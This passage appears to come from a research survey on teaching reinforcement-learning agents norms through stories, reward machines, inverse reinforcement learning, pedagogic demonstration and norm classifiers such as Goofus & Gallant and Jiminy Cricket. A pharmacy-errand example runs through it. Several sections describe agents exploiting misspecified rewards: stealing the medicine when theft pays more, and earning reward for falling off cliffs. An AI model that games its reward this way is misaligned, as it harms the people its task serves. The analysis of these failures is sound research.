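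The games are also easier than the errand in one respect. In a sample transcript from Shopping, the agent without a story also hands money to the staff. Its shortcut is to skip the fitting room, so the experiment doesn't test whether a story can stop an agent from stealing.

### Four characters, and stories by ChatGPT

The next experiment used a fantasy town in which the agent only has to reach a meadow. Peng and colleagues wrote four stories about the journey. An adventurer collects weapons and then treasure, a thief takes gold from a manor and a sermon hall, a lazy bum picks up the donations in the square, and a thug kills a watchmaker who cheated him. Each story produced a different agent, and all four always reached the meadow.

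They then told 29 new participants which character to look for and showed them two transcripts, one from the right agent and one from another. Depending on the character, 58% (thief) to 73% (thug) chose correctly, 12% to 24% chose the wrong agent, and the rest couldn't tell. All four results were significant. The thug is easy to recognise because he attacks someone, but the experiment shows that changing a few sentences is enough to change how an agent acts in the same town.

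In the last experiment, ChatGPT wrote the stories from only a game's opening description and goal, so they included things the games didn't have. The morning routine for *9:05* included coffee, and the shopping trip included a directory of shops. The agents still completed every game. In *9:05*, 71% of judgements rated the agent with the story higher for common sense and 14% rated the other agent higher. In Shopping, the figures were 63% and 25%. The adventurer and the thug also did significantly better than agents without a story, but the thief didn't. The result for the thug is puzzling because, according to an appendix, ChatGPT refused to write a violent story and the researchers left this character out.

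A missing object does no harm because its triple never matches and so never changes the reward. But if the payment has no match, the agent steals, as happened in Quixote when the purchase was missing. If the agent's graph records the payment under a different relation from the story's, buying in the original shop earns 5 + 3m, while waiting once and stealing earns 6 + 3m, so the agent steals regardless of the weight.

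### Hints and walkthroughs

Extra reward can also help an agent reach a goal it already has. *Dialogue Shaping* (Zhou, Peng and Riedl, 2023) replaced the story with a conversation between two copies of ChatGPT, in which one played a character who knew the game and the other asked it how to win. The second copy then turned what it had learned into triples. In one game, the agent had to kill a dragon, which required a sword from another room. An agent trained on the triples with Story Shaping found the best policy after about 10,000 steps, compared with about 90,000 for an agent without them. Here the triples describe steps the agent has to take anyway, so the weight matters much less than in the errand.

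Matching is harder when the agent sees images instead of text. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, gave agents an expert's written walkthrough of a game, divided into instructions. A vision-language model, which represents images and text as lists of numbers in the same space, scored how closely the agent's behaviour resembled the current instruction. They tested this in *Montezuma's Revenge*, in grid puzzles called Minigrid and in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. Higher scores are better:

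| Extra reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Walkthrough | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Walkthrough with correction | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Walkthrough with correction, plus exploration | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The uncorrected walkthrough did not help in *Montezuma's Revenge* and did harm in the other two games. Huang and colleagues traced the problem to rewards for behaviour that didn't follow the instructions. The model gave high scores to recordings played backwards, to instructions with "do not" in front of them, and to pairs of steps in the wrong order. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents earned reward for falling off cliffs. In a separate test with simulated errors, undeserved rewards hurt learning more than missing ones.

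Their correction gives a reward of 1 at most once per instruction, and only if the similarity exceeds a strict threshold. It then subtracts the frequency with which the model has recently classified that instruction as fulfilled, so an instruction that seems to be fulfilled all the time adds almost no reward. Story Shaping already rewards each triple only once. With the correction and an exploration reward together, the agent did much better in *Montezuma's Revenge* than with exploration alone. In Minigrid the two did about equally well, and in Crafter the walkthrough still made the agent's performance worse.

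### Restoring the order and choosing the weight

A reward machine can keep the order of events, which Story Shaping drops. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) defines it as a small automaton with a finite set of internal states. The machine's next state and the agent's reward depend on what is currently true in the world. In one example, the agent earns a reward of 1 only after reaching a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that isn't a triangle.

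For the errand, the machine could start in a state called "unpaid", move to "paid" when the agent pays, and give the 10 points for bringing the medicine home only if it is in "paid". Buying earns 5 and stealing earns −3, so the agent buys. In the long-queue shop, buying earns 1 and stealing still earns −3. If buying takes more than ten steps, the agent stays at home, where it earns 0. Nobody has to choose a story weight, but somebody has to decide which events are conditions. If wearing the blue coat is also a condition and the coat is at the cleaner's, the agent never fetches the medicine.

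*ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to write reward machines from a description of the task, with partial rewards for sub-goals such as collecting a key or opening a door. *RM-VLM* (2026) also produces reward machines from task descriptions, and links the machines to images. A condition could also be useful outside a reward. In *Deriving Character Logic from Storyline as Codified Decision Trees*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extract rules from stories for how a character behaves in particular kinds of scene, and check the rules against the stories. In tests covering 85 characters, role-playing agents that used these rules did substantially better than agents with human-written profiles. A rule such as "if nobody has paid yet, pay" would prevent the second payment for the medicine.

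Other systems have a language model write the extra reward as code. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), the code expresses how the user wants the task done, and it can reward the choice of a subtask as well as single actions. In *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025), the model also adjusts the rules that set the weight of each part of the reward. It does this every 100 rounds of training, using a summary of how much the agent has earned from each part. This saves the designer some tuning, but the summary contains no information about how bad theft is.

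*Text-to-Drive* (2024) trained 18 driving behaviours from written descriptions, using a main reward and an auxiliary reward that a language model wrote. As the driving improved, the larger main reward came to outweigh the auxiliary one. This is fine when the auxiliary reward only has to speed up learning. In the errand, however, the story reward has to keep its influence after the agent has learned to bring the medicine home, because stealing still earns a higher main reward.

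## How a story differs from a demonstration as evidence

In Story Shaping, the designer has to decide how much reward to give for each match with the story, because the method can't infer this from the story itself. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer rewards from examples. Whether it could infer them from a story depends on how a story differs from a demonstration.

In the same pharmacy, the agent could replay the recorded purchase without understanding it, but it can't act on a story until someone supplies the event correspondence. Unlike a recording, a story can also present events out of order, as in "She came home with the medicine, having paid for it."

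Recordings of ten errands show how often the shopper steals, and inverse reinforcement learning uses that frequency to estimate how much she minds theft. Ten tellings of one story can't provide that frequency because they all describe the same errand.

A story can include things that a camera doesn't record, such as the reason in "She waited because the others had arrived first." Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that people judge actions by intentions, reasons, norms and what the person would otherwise have done, and that inferred preferences alone don't capture these.

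### Explaining the examples or staying within them

Harrison and colleagues treat Quixote's stories as a "space of believable behaviors", whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains its examples.

The two approaches can lead to different behaviour. Suppose that in ten examples of the errand, nine shoppers wait in turn and one jumps the queue and pays. Under the original reward, waiting earns 5 and jumping the queue earns 6. To make waiting nine times as likely, maximum entropy IRL has to add a penalty of about 3.2 for jumping the queue, so an agent that plans with the learned reward waits. A method that accepts every route in the examples equally lets the agent jump the queue, which saves a step.

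Quixote itself falls somewhere in between, since its rewards in Pharmacy World favoured events that more stories mentioned.

Treating examples as a space makes most sense when different actions serve the same norm. Arnold and colleagues describe two people responding to someone in pain. One calls a nurse and the other holds the sufferer's hand, but both are following the norm of attending to someone in pain. If one response is rarer, that doesn't make it wrong.

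Bayesian IRL makes the contrast less sharp, because a space of acceptable behaviour can be written as a reward function that gives every route inside the space the same high reward and every other route a very low one. The candidate goals used earlier to explain the size principle had this form. In the ten examples above, the queue-jumper rules out the goal that requires waiting. The goal of paying, with or without waiting, allows two routes, and the goal of bringing the medicine home by any means allows three, so the examples favour the first by (3/2)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The agent becomes 98% sure that theft is unacceptable and has no preference between the two honest routes. It therefore jumps the queue, as it would under the story method.

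Harrison and colleagues' contrast is between two assumptions about the examples, and a designer could make either one about stories or demonstrations. The contrast is also weaker when there is only one story, because a single plot is a list of events and the agent can choose only how to get from one event to the next.

### One formula for both

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses one model for demonstrations, language and many other signals, treating each as a person's choice from a set of options. A grounding function, ψ, maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. When a person switches a robot off, for instance, the options were to press the off button or do nothing. Pressing it stands for the robot stopping where it is, and doing nothing stands for the robot carrying on. By pressing the button, the person shows that stopping was better.

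The probability of choosing option c under reward r is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options c′. If an option fits several trajectories, r(ψ(c)) is their average return.

For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have taken, and each represents only itself. With the errand's two original routes and β = 1, the probability of a purchase is, as before, 0.119 for w = 0 and 0.881 for w = −4. Jeon and colleagues point out that Bayesian IRL is an exact instance of their model.

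For language, the options are the sentences that the person might have used, and each sentence stands for a random choice among the trajectories that fit it. If the teller could have used three sentences about the errand, the formula gives:

| Sentence | Routes that fit | Average return | Probability if w = 0 | Probability if w = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She paid for the medicine and brought it home" | Buying | 5 | 9% | 67% |
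| "She brought the medicine home" | Both | 6 + w/2 | 24% | 24% |
| "She brought the medicine home without paying" | Stealing | 7 + w | 67% | 9% |

The sentence about paying multiplies the odds in favour of w = −4 by 7.4, as a recorded purchase does, while the vague sentence leaves the odds unchanged.

Comparing a sentence with its alternatives can also prevent overly literal readings. Jeon and colleagues give the example of "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. Someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so, and the formula reflects this because "stay still" is among the options.

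### What the formula needs to know about the teller

The calculation depends on a list of possible sentences and on what each of them means, and nobody has either for real storytellers. Omissions are especially hard to interpret. Many people would describe an ordinary purchase with the vague sentence, because everybody knows that customers pay. Other people mention every payment. If the three sentences stay the same and only the teller's habit changes, the vague sentence has very different effects:

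| The teller's habit | Route that the vague sentence describes | Probability of w = −4, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no hint either way | Buying or stealing | 50% |
| Leaves out whatever is normal | Buying | 81% |
| Mentions every payment | Stealing | 19% |

The sentence doesn't show which row applies, so to learn from it, the agent needs a model of what the teller considers too obvious to mention.

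Demonstrations have a milder version of this problem. Jeon and colleagues warn that when a person chooses from options the robot can't observe, the robot may be wrong about what those options were. If the shopper never noticed that the medicine was within reach, buying it was her only route, and her purchase is no evidence about theft. A designer can at least work out the possible routes from a model of the pharmacy, but has no comparable way to list the sentences that might have occurred to somebody.

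The formula also treats a sentence as a request that describes what the speaker wants the robot to do, but people tell stories for other reasons too. If someone describes a robbery to amuse a friend, an agent that treats the robber's actions as instructions will learn the wrong reward.

### When the demonstrator is teaching

A storyteller has a listener in mind, and a demonstrator may have an observer in mind too. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook making dinner works efficiently, but one teaching a beginner might wash her hands conspicuously after touching the raw meat.

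Their model starts with an observer who assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task and infers her reward R with Bayes' theorem. The teacher then chooses a trajectory ζ with a probability proportional to

P(R | ζ)^α

where P(R | ζ) is the probability that this observer would assign to the true reward after seeing ζ. The larger α is, the more strongly the teacher favours the most informative trajectory.

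Suppose the shopper's true w in the errand is −8, and the observer considers −4 and −8 equally likely. She will record one purchase, either at the original shop or at the one with the long queue. A purchase at the original shop would raise the observer's probability of −8 to 53%, and one at the long-queue shop would raise it to 88%. She chooses the long queue 62% of the time at α = 1 and 93% at α = 5. A shopper who only wanted medicine would nearly always avoid that queue, since buying there earns 1 instead of 5.

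Ho and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 60 people recruited online. In the first, participants moved to one of three possible goals on a grid. Half just had to reach the goal, and the others had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, one way of entering made the destination clearer. People who were showing a partner the goal entered that way on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the others.

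In the second experiment, each tile colour was either safe or worth −2 points, and participants knew which colours were safe. Those who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it wandered across several safe colours and revisited tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for those only doing it. The two groups earned about the same number of points, since walking on safe tiles lost them no points. Ho and colleagues then gave the recordings to a standard IRL algorithm that assumed everyone was simply doing the task. It learned the true rewards better from the people who were showing the task.

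*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds this incentive to teach into the problem. It describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so both benefit when she teaches and the robot learns. This setup also avoids having the robot simply adopt the human's goals as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee should learn that she wants coffee, without wanting any itself.

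"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52 and she acts as though the robot weren't there, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot using standard IRL learns only that θ is above 0.5. If it considered all values equally likely at first, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, her own work is worth only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

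Even when the robot expects expert behaviour, that isn't always the best way to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect users to depart from expert behaviour. Waiting can be the most informative action. In a cooking example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the human waits because picking up an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot.

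### The cost of wrongly assuming a teacher

If people teach, it seems natural to build robots that expect to be taught. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that this can be the riskier assumption. They compare a literal robot, which assumes that the person is simply doing the task, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that she is teaching a literal robot. They prove that a pedagogic robot with a person who isn't teaching never does better than a literal robot with a person who is. The proof has three steps:

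1. With a teacher, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it is designed to respond as well as possible to teachers.
2. With a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as a person who isn't teaching, because her lessons are meant for that robot.
3. With a person who isn't teaching, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because it is designed for such people.

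Of the four combinations, the pedagogic robot therefore ranks highest when paired with a person who is teaching and lowest when paired with one who isn't.

In the errand example, the shopper, whose w is −8, buys medicine in the original shop because it is nearby, but the agent wrongly thinks she chose that shop as a lesson (α = 1). It reasons that a teacher with w = −8 would probably have gone to the long-queue shop, so it becomes 68% sure that w is −4. When it visits the long-queue shop, it steals, because stealing has an expected return of about 1.7 and buying returns 1. A literal agent would give w = −4 a probability of only 47% and would buy. The opposite mistake does no harm here. If she joins the long queue as a lesson and the agent takes this for an ordinary errand, the agent becomes 88% sure that w is −8 and buys.

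Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on recordings from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. As the proof suggests, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot even with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, which hurts the pedagogic robot more. Having the robot estimate how much each person was teaching didn't help. They also found that a model that predicts people's actions better can lead to worse inferences about their goals.

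The literal assumption is therefore a reasonable default for demonstrations but less useful for stories. If an agent takes the vague sentence about the medicine literally, it learns nothing about theft. It can learn more only by assuming something about the teller's habits, and that assumption may be wrong.

### When telling works better than showing

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) directly compared the two ways of teaching. In the first experiment, 416 participants worked in pairs of one teacher and one learner. The learner steered a figure around a screen and had eight seconds to collect objects, each worth +1 or −1. The objects differed in colour, in shape and in whether they were solid or hollow, and a hidden rule connected these features to the values. The teacher could see the values but couldn't collect anything. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent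 the learner chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched.

The rules had three levels of complexity. A simple rule might make all blue objects valuable, while a more complex one might make solid pink and hollow blue objects valuable. At the end, learners gave the value of each of the eight possible objects. At average complexity, the odds of a correct answer were about twice as high with language as with demonstration, and the advantage of language grew with complexity. Learners who had watched demonstrations also tended to settle on rules that were too simple. For example, if the teacher collected mostly triangles, a learner might conclude that all triangles, and nothing else, were valuable.

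To find out why language worked better, Sumers and colleagues ran a second experiment with 568 participants. Half of the teachers could see which objects were valuable but not their colour, shape or filling. This made teaching by language much less effective, because they had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative". It had little effect on teaching by demonstration, since a teacher can collect valuable objects without knowing what they have in common. Three quarters of all demonstrations earned the highest possible score for the round. With the more complex rules, learners found the task hard even though their demonstration teachers found it easy.

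Computer simulations in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) show a similar pattern. Agents that taught by demonstration did better on easy tasks, and agents that taught by language did better on hard ones.

These results only partly apply to stories. Most of the successful teachers in Sumers and colleagues' experiments stated a rule, whereas a story describes a single case. A story still has some of the advantage because its words are abstract. "She paid" covers both coins and cards, while a recording would show only one of them. A conditional rule such as "pay unless the clinic has already paid" takes one sentence to state, but would take at least two demonstrations to show, and the agent might still infer the wrong rule from them.

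The second experiment resembles the problem of matching story events to actions. Teachers who couldn't see the objects as the learner did lost the benefit of language, and a storyteller who has never seen the agent's environment has a similar problem. People also leave things out when they teach on purpose. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), an earlier paper with a nearly identical title, many teachers immediately named the most valuable objects, pink circles, but said only later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

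Sumers and colleagues tested only one-way communication about rules of this type. They note that teachers of music, dance, sport and cooking rely heavily on demonstration even though these fields have large specialised vocabularies.

### Rules that depend on what happened earlier

So far, the agent's state has included whether it has paid. If the state instead includes only the agent's location and whether it holds the medicine, a buyer and a thief who leave the counter with the medicine are in the same state, so any penalty for leaving falls on both. The designer could reward paying, but paying no longer changes the state. A reward large enough to make one payment worthwhile therefore makes the next one worthwhile too, and the agent stands at the counter paying forever. No reward defined on these states and actions makes the agent pay exactly once.

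Arnold and colleagues raise this as a general objection to using inverse reinforcement learning to teach norms. Their example has three states, A, B and C. The agent can move from A or C only to B, and from B to either of the others. The norms require an agent that came to B from A to go on to C, and one that came from C to go on to A. A demonstrator who follows the norms therefore alternates between two actions in B. But for any reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, some best policy always takes the same action in B and breaks a norm half the time. At most, the reward can make both actions equally good, which gives the agent no reason to alternate. Choosing between them at random also breaks a norm half the time.

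The simplest reply is to add memory to the state. One extra bit, recording whether the agent came from A or C, solves the example, and the "paid" entry in the errand's state serves the same purpose. Arnold and colleagues accept that this works but object that something other than inverse reinforcement learning has to choose what to remember. Storing the entire history would avoid that choice, but then the agent would never be in the same state twice and couldn't generalise from one situation to another.

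A story can help determine which past events an agent should remember, because the events people mention are often the ones that matter later. Quixote's trajectory tree already serves as such a memory. Harrison and colleagues note that the size of the learning problem grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree, which is far more manageable than storing every possible history. But if the storytellers leave out an event, such as a payment, it will be missing from the agent's memory too.

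Arnold and colleagues prefer to state norms explicitly in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "next". A norm for the errand could be "always, if you hold medicine that nobody has paid for, do not leave". Planning algorithms can find the policies most likely to satisfy such norms, and the agent then chooses the one among them with the highest reward. Nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for a theft.

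The norms could come from instructions in ordinary language, which existing programs can translate into temporal logic. The agent could also infer them from behaviour by looking for a small automaton, similar to a reward machine, that accepts runs that follow the norm and rejects runs that break it. Arnold and colleagues describe inferring norms this way as a promising but still difficult problem. A recording can also be ambiguous, since one purchase fits both "pay before leaving" and "wait before paying". Recordings of well-behaved people contain no runs that break the norm, but a story about a shoplifter could provide one.

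### Combining a recording with a story

The two kinds of example leave different questions open:

| What the agent needs to know | Recordings of the errand | A story about the errand |
|---|---|---|
| Which details matter | Everything appears, with nothing marked as important | The teller's selection gives a hint |
| How often the shopper slips | Visible after many errands | Not shown |
| Why she waits or pays | Not shown | The teller can say |
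| What she would do in another shop | Requires a visit | The teller can describe it, even if the shop doesn't exist yet |
| What the agent has to assume | Which routes she knew about and how reliably she chooses | The same, plus what the teller could have said and tends to leave out |

In Jeon and colleagues' model, an agent can combine signals by multiplying their probabilities if each signal depends only on the person's reward. Each signal can have its own β.

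The agent considers three possible rewards for the shopper equally likely. She may gain 4 points from standing in line and not mind theft at all, or she may have a theft penalty of w = −4 or w = −8. The agent has ten recordings from the original pharmacy, nine of a purchase and one of a theft. At β = 1, the single theft is strong evidence against w = −8, but recordings from this shop can't distinguish the first two rewards, because everyone who stands in line there has to pay.

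The shopper then tells a story about the pharmacy with the self-service counter, where people can stand in line without paying: "She waited in line, paid at the machine and took the medicine home." She could instead have described someone who waits and doesn't pay, or someone who takes the medicine at once. She has time to choose her words, so let β be 3. If she only liked standing in line, the story without payment would score one point more, because it saves a step. Her actual story is therefore strong evidence that she minds theft, but says almost nothing about how much:

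| Possible reward | After the recordings alone | After the story alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 for standing in line, no penalty for theft | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| w = −4 | 48% | 49% | 90% |
| w = −8 | 3% | 49% | 6% |

The agent learns from the story that payment matters, and from the recordings roughly how much it matters. Neither is enough on its own to identify the reward, but together they make the agent 90% sure of it.

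This calculation ignores the possibility that the shopper told this particular story because she realised the recordings left the question open. Jeon and colleagues suggest that a person's choice between types of feedback is evidence about the reward, and they extend their formula to cover it. An agent using this extension could learn from her choice to tell a story rather than record another errand, but it would also need a model of how she makes that choice.

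## Learning from stories which actions are acceptable

The shopper's examples all show someone behaving well, except for one recorded theft. Stories can also show people behaving badly and make it clear that they shouldn't. With enough examples of both kinds, a designer can train a classifier to estimate whether a described action is socially acceptable. The agent then works on its own task instead of following a plot, and the classifier steers it away from unacceptable ways of doing that task. Researchers call such a classifier, trained before the task begins, a normative prior.

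### A comic that supplies its own labels

Most stories don't state which events are wrong, because authors assume readers know. *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has run in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s, is an exception. It shows two boys in everyday situations. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always behaves badly, so the character's name labels the action.

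Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, turned the strip into training data as follows:

1. They took the text of the strips from 1995 to 2017 and left out older ones, because social conventions have changed.
2. They labelled everything Gallant does as acceptable and everything Goofus does as unacceptable.
3. They replaced the names with pronouns. Otherwise a classifier could get every answer right by looking for the word "Goofus".
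4. They used half of the 1,387 sentences for training and kept the other half for testing.

They trained two smaller neural networks (a BiLSTM and a DPCNN) and two language models pretrained on large amounts of text (BERT and XLNet). They then tested the classifiers on two other sets of sentences, first without further training and then after some training on the new material. One set was from *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, and the other from summaries of science-fiction films and series. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last row, calculated from the reported precision and recall, is the accuracy of always giving the more common label.

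| Model | Comic | *Plotto*, no further training | *Plotto*, further training | Science fiction, no further training | Science fiction, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 68.7 | 63.6 | 73.7 | 51.1 | 64.1 |
| DPCNN | 75.4 | 52.5 | 74.8 | 52.1 | 64.6 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 65.0 | 87.4 |
| XLNet | 84.6 | 54.3 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 83.9 |
| More common label | 51 | 74 | 74 | 63 | 63 |

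The result on the comic is strong. BERT's 74.1% on *Plotto* without further training is no better than giving every sentence the same label, so the transfer is much weaker than it looks. BERT had still learned something, because its answers correlated with the correct ones at 0.34, where guessing would give 0.

The transfer tests were also easier than real life, because the researchers discarded ambiguous sentences. Five people labelled each sentence, and those on which they disagreed too much, about 40% of the total, were removed. The labellers had to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, which isn't quite the same as whether it is wrong. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019), a preprint of the same work, gives examples from the two sets. Forging a friend's name to escape debt is labelled unacceptable, while the behaviour labelled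 acceptable includes two characters travelling home to report what happened, which is merely unremarkable.

Twenty people who labelled sentences from the comic agreed with its labels 82% of the time, less often than BERT did. But BERT had been trained on almost 700 sentences from the same strip, so its higher score is due more to familiarity with the comic than to good judgement.

Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, report 94% for a newer BERT classifier on the comic's text. A program that detects positive and negative sentiment reached only 62%, so the classifier had learned more than the tone of the wording. On the 819 sentences that also had pictures, however, the best classifier reached 73% from text alone and 77% from text and pictures together. It trained on 655 sentences, nearly as many as the 2020 classifier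 that scored 91%, so the amount of data can't explain the drop, and the researchers don't offer another explanation.

### Combining what is useful with what is acceptable

The agent needs a way to weigh the classifier's judgement against its own estimate of what is useful. Policy shaping is one such technique. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, designed it for a person who watches an agent learn and calls its actions right or wrong. Converting those comments into rewards would require somebody to decide how many points a "wrong" is worth. Griffith and colleagues instead treat the comments as evidence about which action is best, and multiply the resulting probabilities by the ones the agent has learned from its reward. With a classifier in place of the person, the rule becomes

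P(choose a) ∝ P(a is useful) × P(a is acceptable)

where the products are rescaled to add up to 1.

In the errand, the agent must choose between waiting and taking the medicine without paying. Under the original reward, these have values of 6 and 8, which the noisy-choice formula with β = 1 turns into probabilities of 0.119 and 0.881. Suppose the classifier gives waiting a 95% chance of being acceptable and theft a 5% chance:

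| Action | Useful | Acceptable | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.119 | 0.95 | 0.113 | 72% |
| Take without paying | 0.881 | 0.05 | 0.044 | 28% |

An agent that always takes the most probable action now waits. But the result depends on β, which sets how sharply the agent distinguishes better actions from worse ones. At β = 3, the usefulness of theft rises to 0.998 and the final probability of waiting falls to 4.5%, although the classifier's judgement hasn't changed.

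Griffith and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the person and the reward favour the same action. Under that assumption, multiplying the probabilities is a sound way to combine two independent pieces of evidence about one question. But whether an action is useful and whether it is acceptable are different questions, and in the pharmacy they have opposite answers. The product is then only a compromise, and somebody still has to decide how much weight to give usefulness and acceptability.

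### Three small worlds

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used the comic's classifier to steer agents in three text worlds. Their version of policy shaping multiplies raw scores, before any conversion into probabilities:

L′ₐ = Lₐ × (Nₐ − Uₐ)

Lₐ is the score that the agent's network gives action a. Nₐ and Uₐ are the classifier's scores for "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

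Raw scores can be negative, which can make a bad action more likely. Suppose the network gives waiting a score of 1 and theft a score of −1, so the agent would steal 12% of the time. If the classifier's difference is 1 for waiting and −2 for theft, multiplying gives new scores of 1 and 2, and the agent steals 73% of the time. The network and the classifier both rated theft below waiting, but their two negative values for theft multiply to a positive score, and nothing in the published formula prevents this.

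They also tested two agents that multiply the task reward by the classifier's output, one using Nₐ and the other using Nₐ − Uₐ. The second would backfire in the errand, because multiplying the −1 for taking the medicine by −2 gives a reward of 2.

Each world sets the task against good behaviour in a different way:

| World | Where the conflict lies | Task reward with policy shaping | Behaviour with policy shaping |
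|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Helping teammates before a match is optional | Maximum | About 40% of actions were helpful or considerate ones |
| Superhero | Beating an informant and shooting a robber is the shorter route | Maximum | Mostly the peaceful route, but not consistently |
| Clerk | Each time a post-office clerk helps someone, a form no longer earns reward | About 40% of the highest observed | Far more helping than any other agent |

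In the superhero world, an agent with no classifier learned to prefer the violent route, while the two agents with modified rewards took the peaceful one almost every time. In the post office, those two agents hardly ever helped anyone. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the extra reward didn't make up for the lost forms. Helping a customer also earns zero reward, so multiplying that reward adds nothing. Policy shaping did produce help, but it reduced the task reward by more than half. Some loss was unavoidable because the researchers built a conflict between helping and the task into that world.

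The classifier was unreliable outside the comic. Fifty online workers had written descriptions of the actions, and the classifier scored three descriptions of each. On average, it rated "annoy teammates" (0.345 to 0.218) and "shoot robbers" (0.324 to 0.289) as more acceptable than unacceptable, but "go south" as more unacceptable than acceptable (0.365 to 0.279). The wording of a description can also affect whether an agent takes the action. In the superhero world, an agent mixed peaceful and violent actions with one of three sets of descriptions, but strongly preferred the peaceful ones with the other two.

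### Norms in commercial text games

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, moved to the much larger worlds of 25 text adventures from the game company Infocom. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking which actions are harmful or helpful, and to what degree. The games often reward bad behaviour. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the rewarded actions were immoral.

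The agents don't see these labels, which serve only to score them. A language model trained on everyday moral judgements acts as the classifier, and the agent chooses actions by

Q′(a) = Q(a) − 10 if the immorality score of a is above a threshold, and Q(a) otherwise

In the errand, flagging the theft would lower its value from 8 to −2, so the agent would wait. The hard threshold worked better than subtracting an amount in proportion to the score, because small errors by the classifier then had no effect. The average immorality score fell from 3.13 to 1.90 and the share of the game completed barely changed, from 3.68% to 3.64%. (The text of the paper gives the reduction in immorality as 64%, but these figures make it 39%.)

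Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, apply the norms earlier, when the agent learns which actions to consider at all. Their agent, GALAD, uses Delphi, a model with 11 billion parameters trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Some of these come from collections of short stories and anecdotes. Running Delphi at every step would take too much computation, so they use it once, on transcripts of other games. A much smaller language model learns from these transcripts to propose actions, and each example counts in proportion to

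1 − P(bad | context, action)

The agent then uses Q-learning to choose among the proposals, with only the game's reward.

Suppose the transcripts contain waiting and theft equally often, and Delphi gives waiting a 5% chance of being bad and theft a 95% chance. The small model then proposes theft 5% of the time. If it makes ten proposals at the counter, there is still a 40% chance that at least one is theft. GALAD makes bad actions rarer among the proposals but doesn't lower their value, so if theft is proposed, the agent will probably choose it because it has a higher value than waiting.

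Ammanabrolu and colleagues compared it with other agents on the same 25 games, ignoring how serious each harm was:

| Agent | Harm | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' policy shaping | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD with policy shaping added | 1.33 | 3.54% |
| GALAD with a reward penalty added | 1.53 | 2.45% |
| GALAD with policy shaping by the true labels | 0.45 | 3.52% |

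They report that their agent does 25% less harm than the policy-shaping agent per percentage point of the game completed. Harm itself fell by 15%. They conclude that norms needn't reduce competence, and that adding penalties during training creates a harder problem with two competing objectives. The table supports this for agents that complete less than 4% of a game, but it is little evidence about capable players. The expert walkthroughs, which complete every game, score 14.12 on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure of immorality, several times as much as any of the agents.

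### What bad examples add, and where they fail

Unlike Story Shaping, a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant* can penalise theft, queue-jumping and other shortcuts that the designer never thought of, and the same classifier works for many tasks. However, it doesn't give the agent a goal. An agent that stays in bed does nothing unacceptable, so the agent still needs a task reward or a positive story to make it bring the medicine home.

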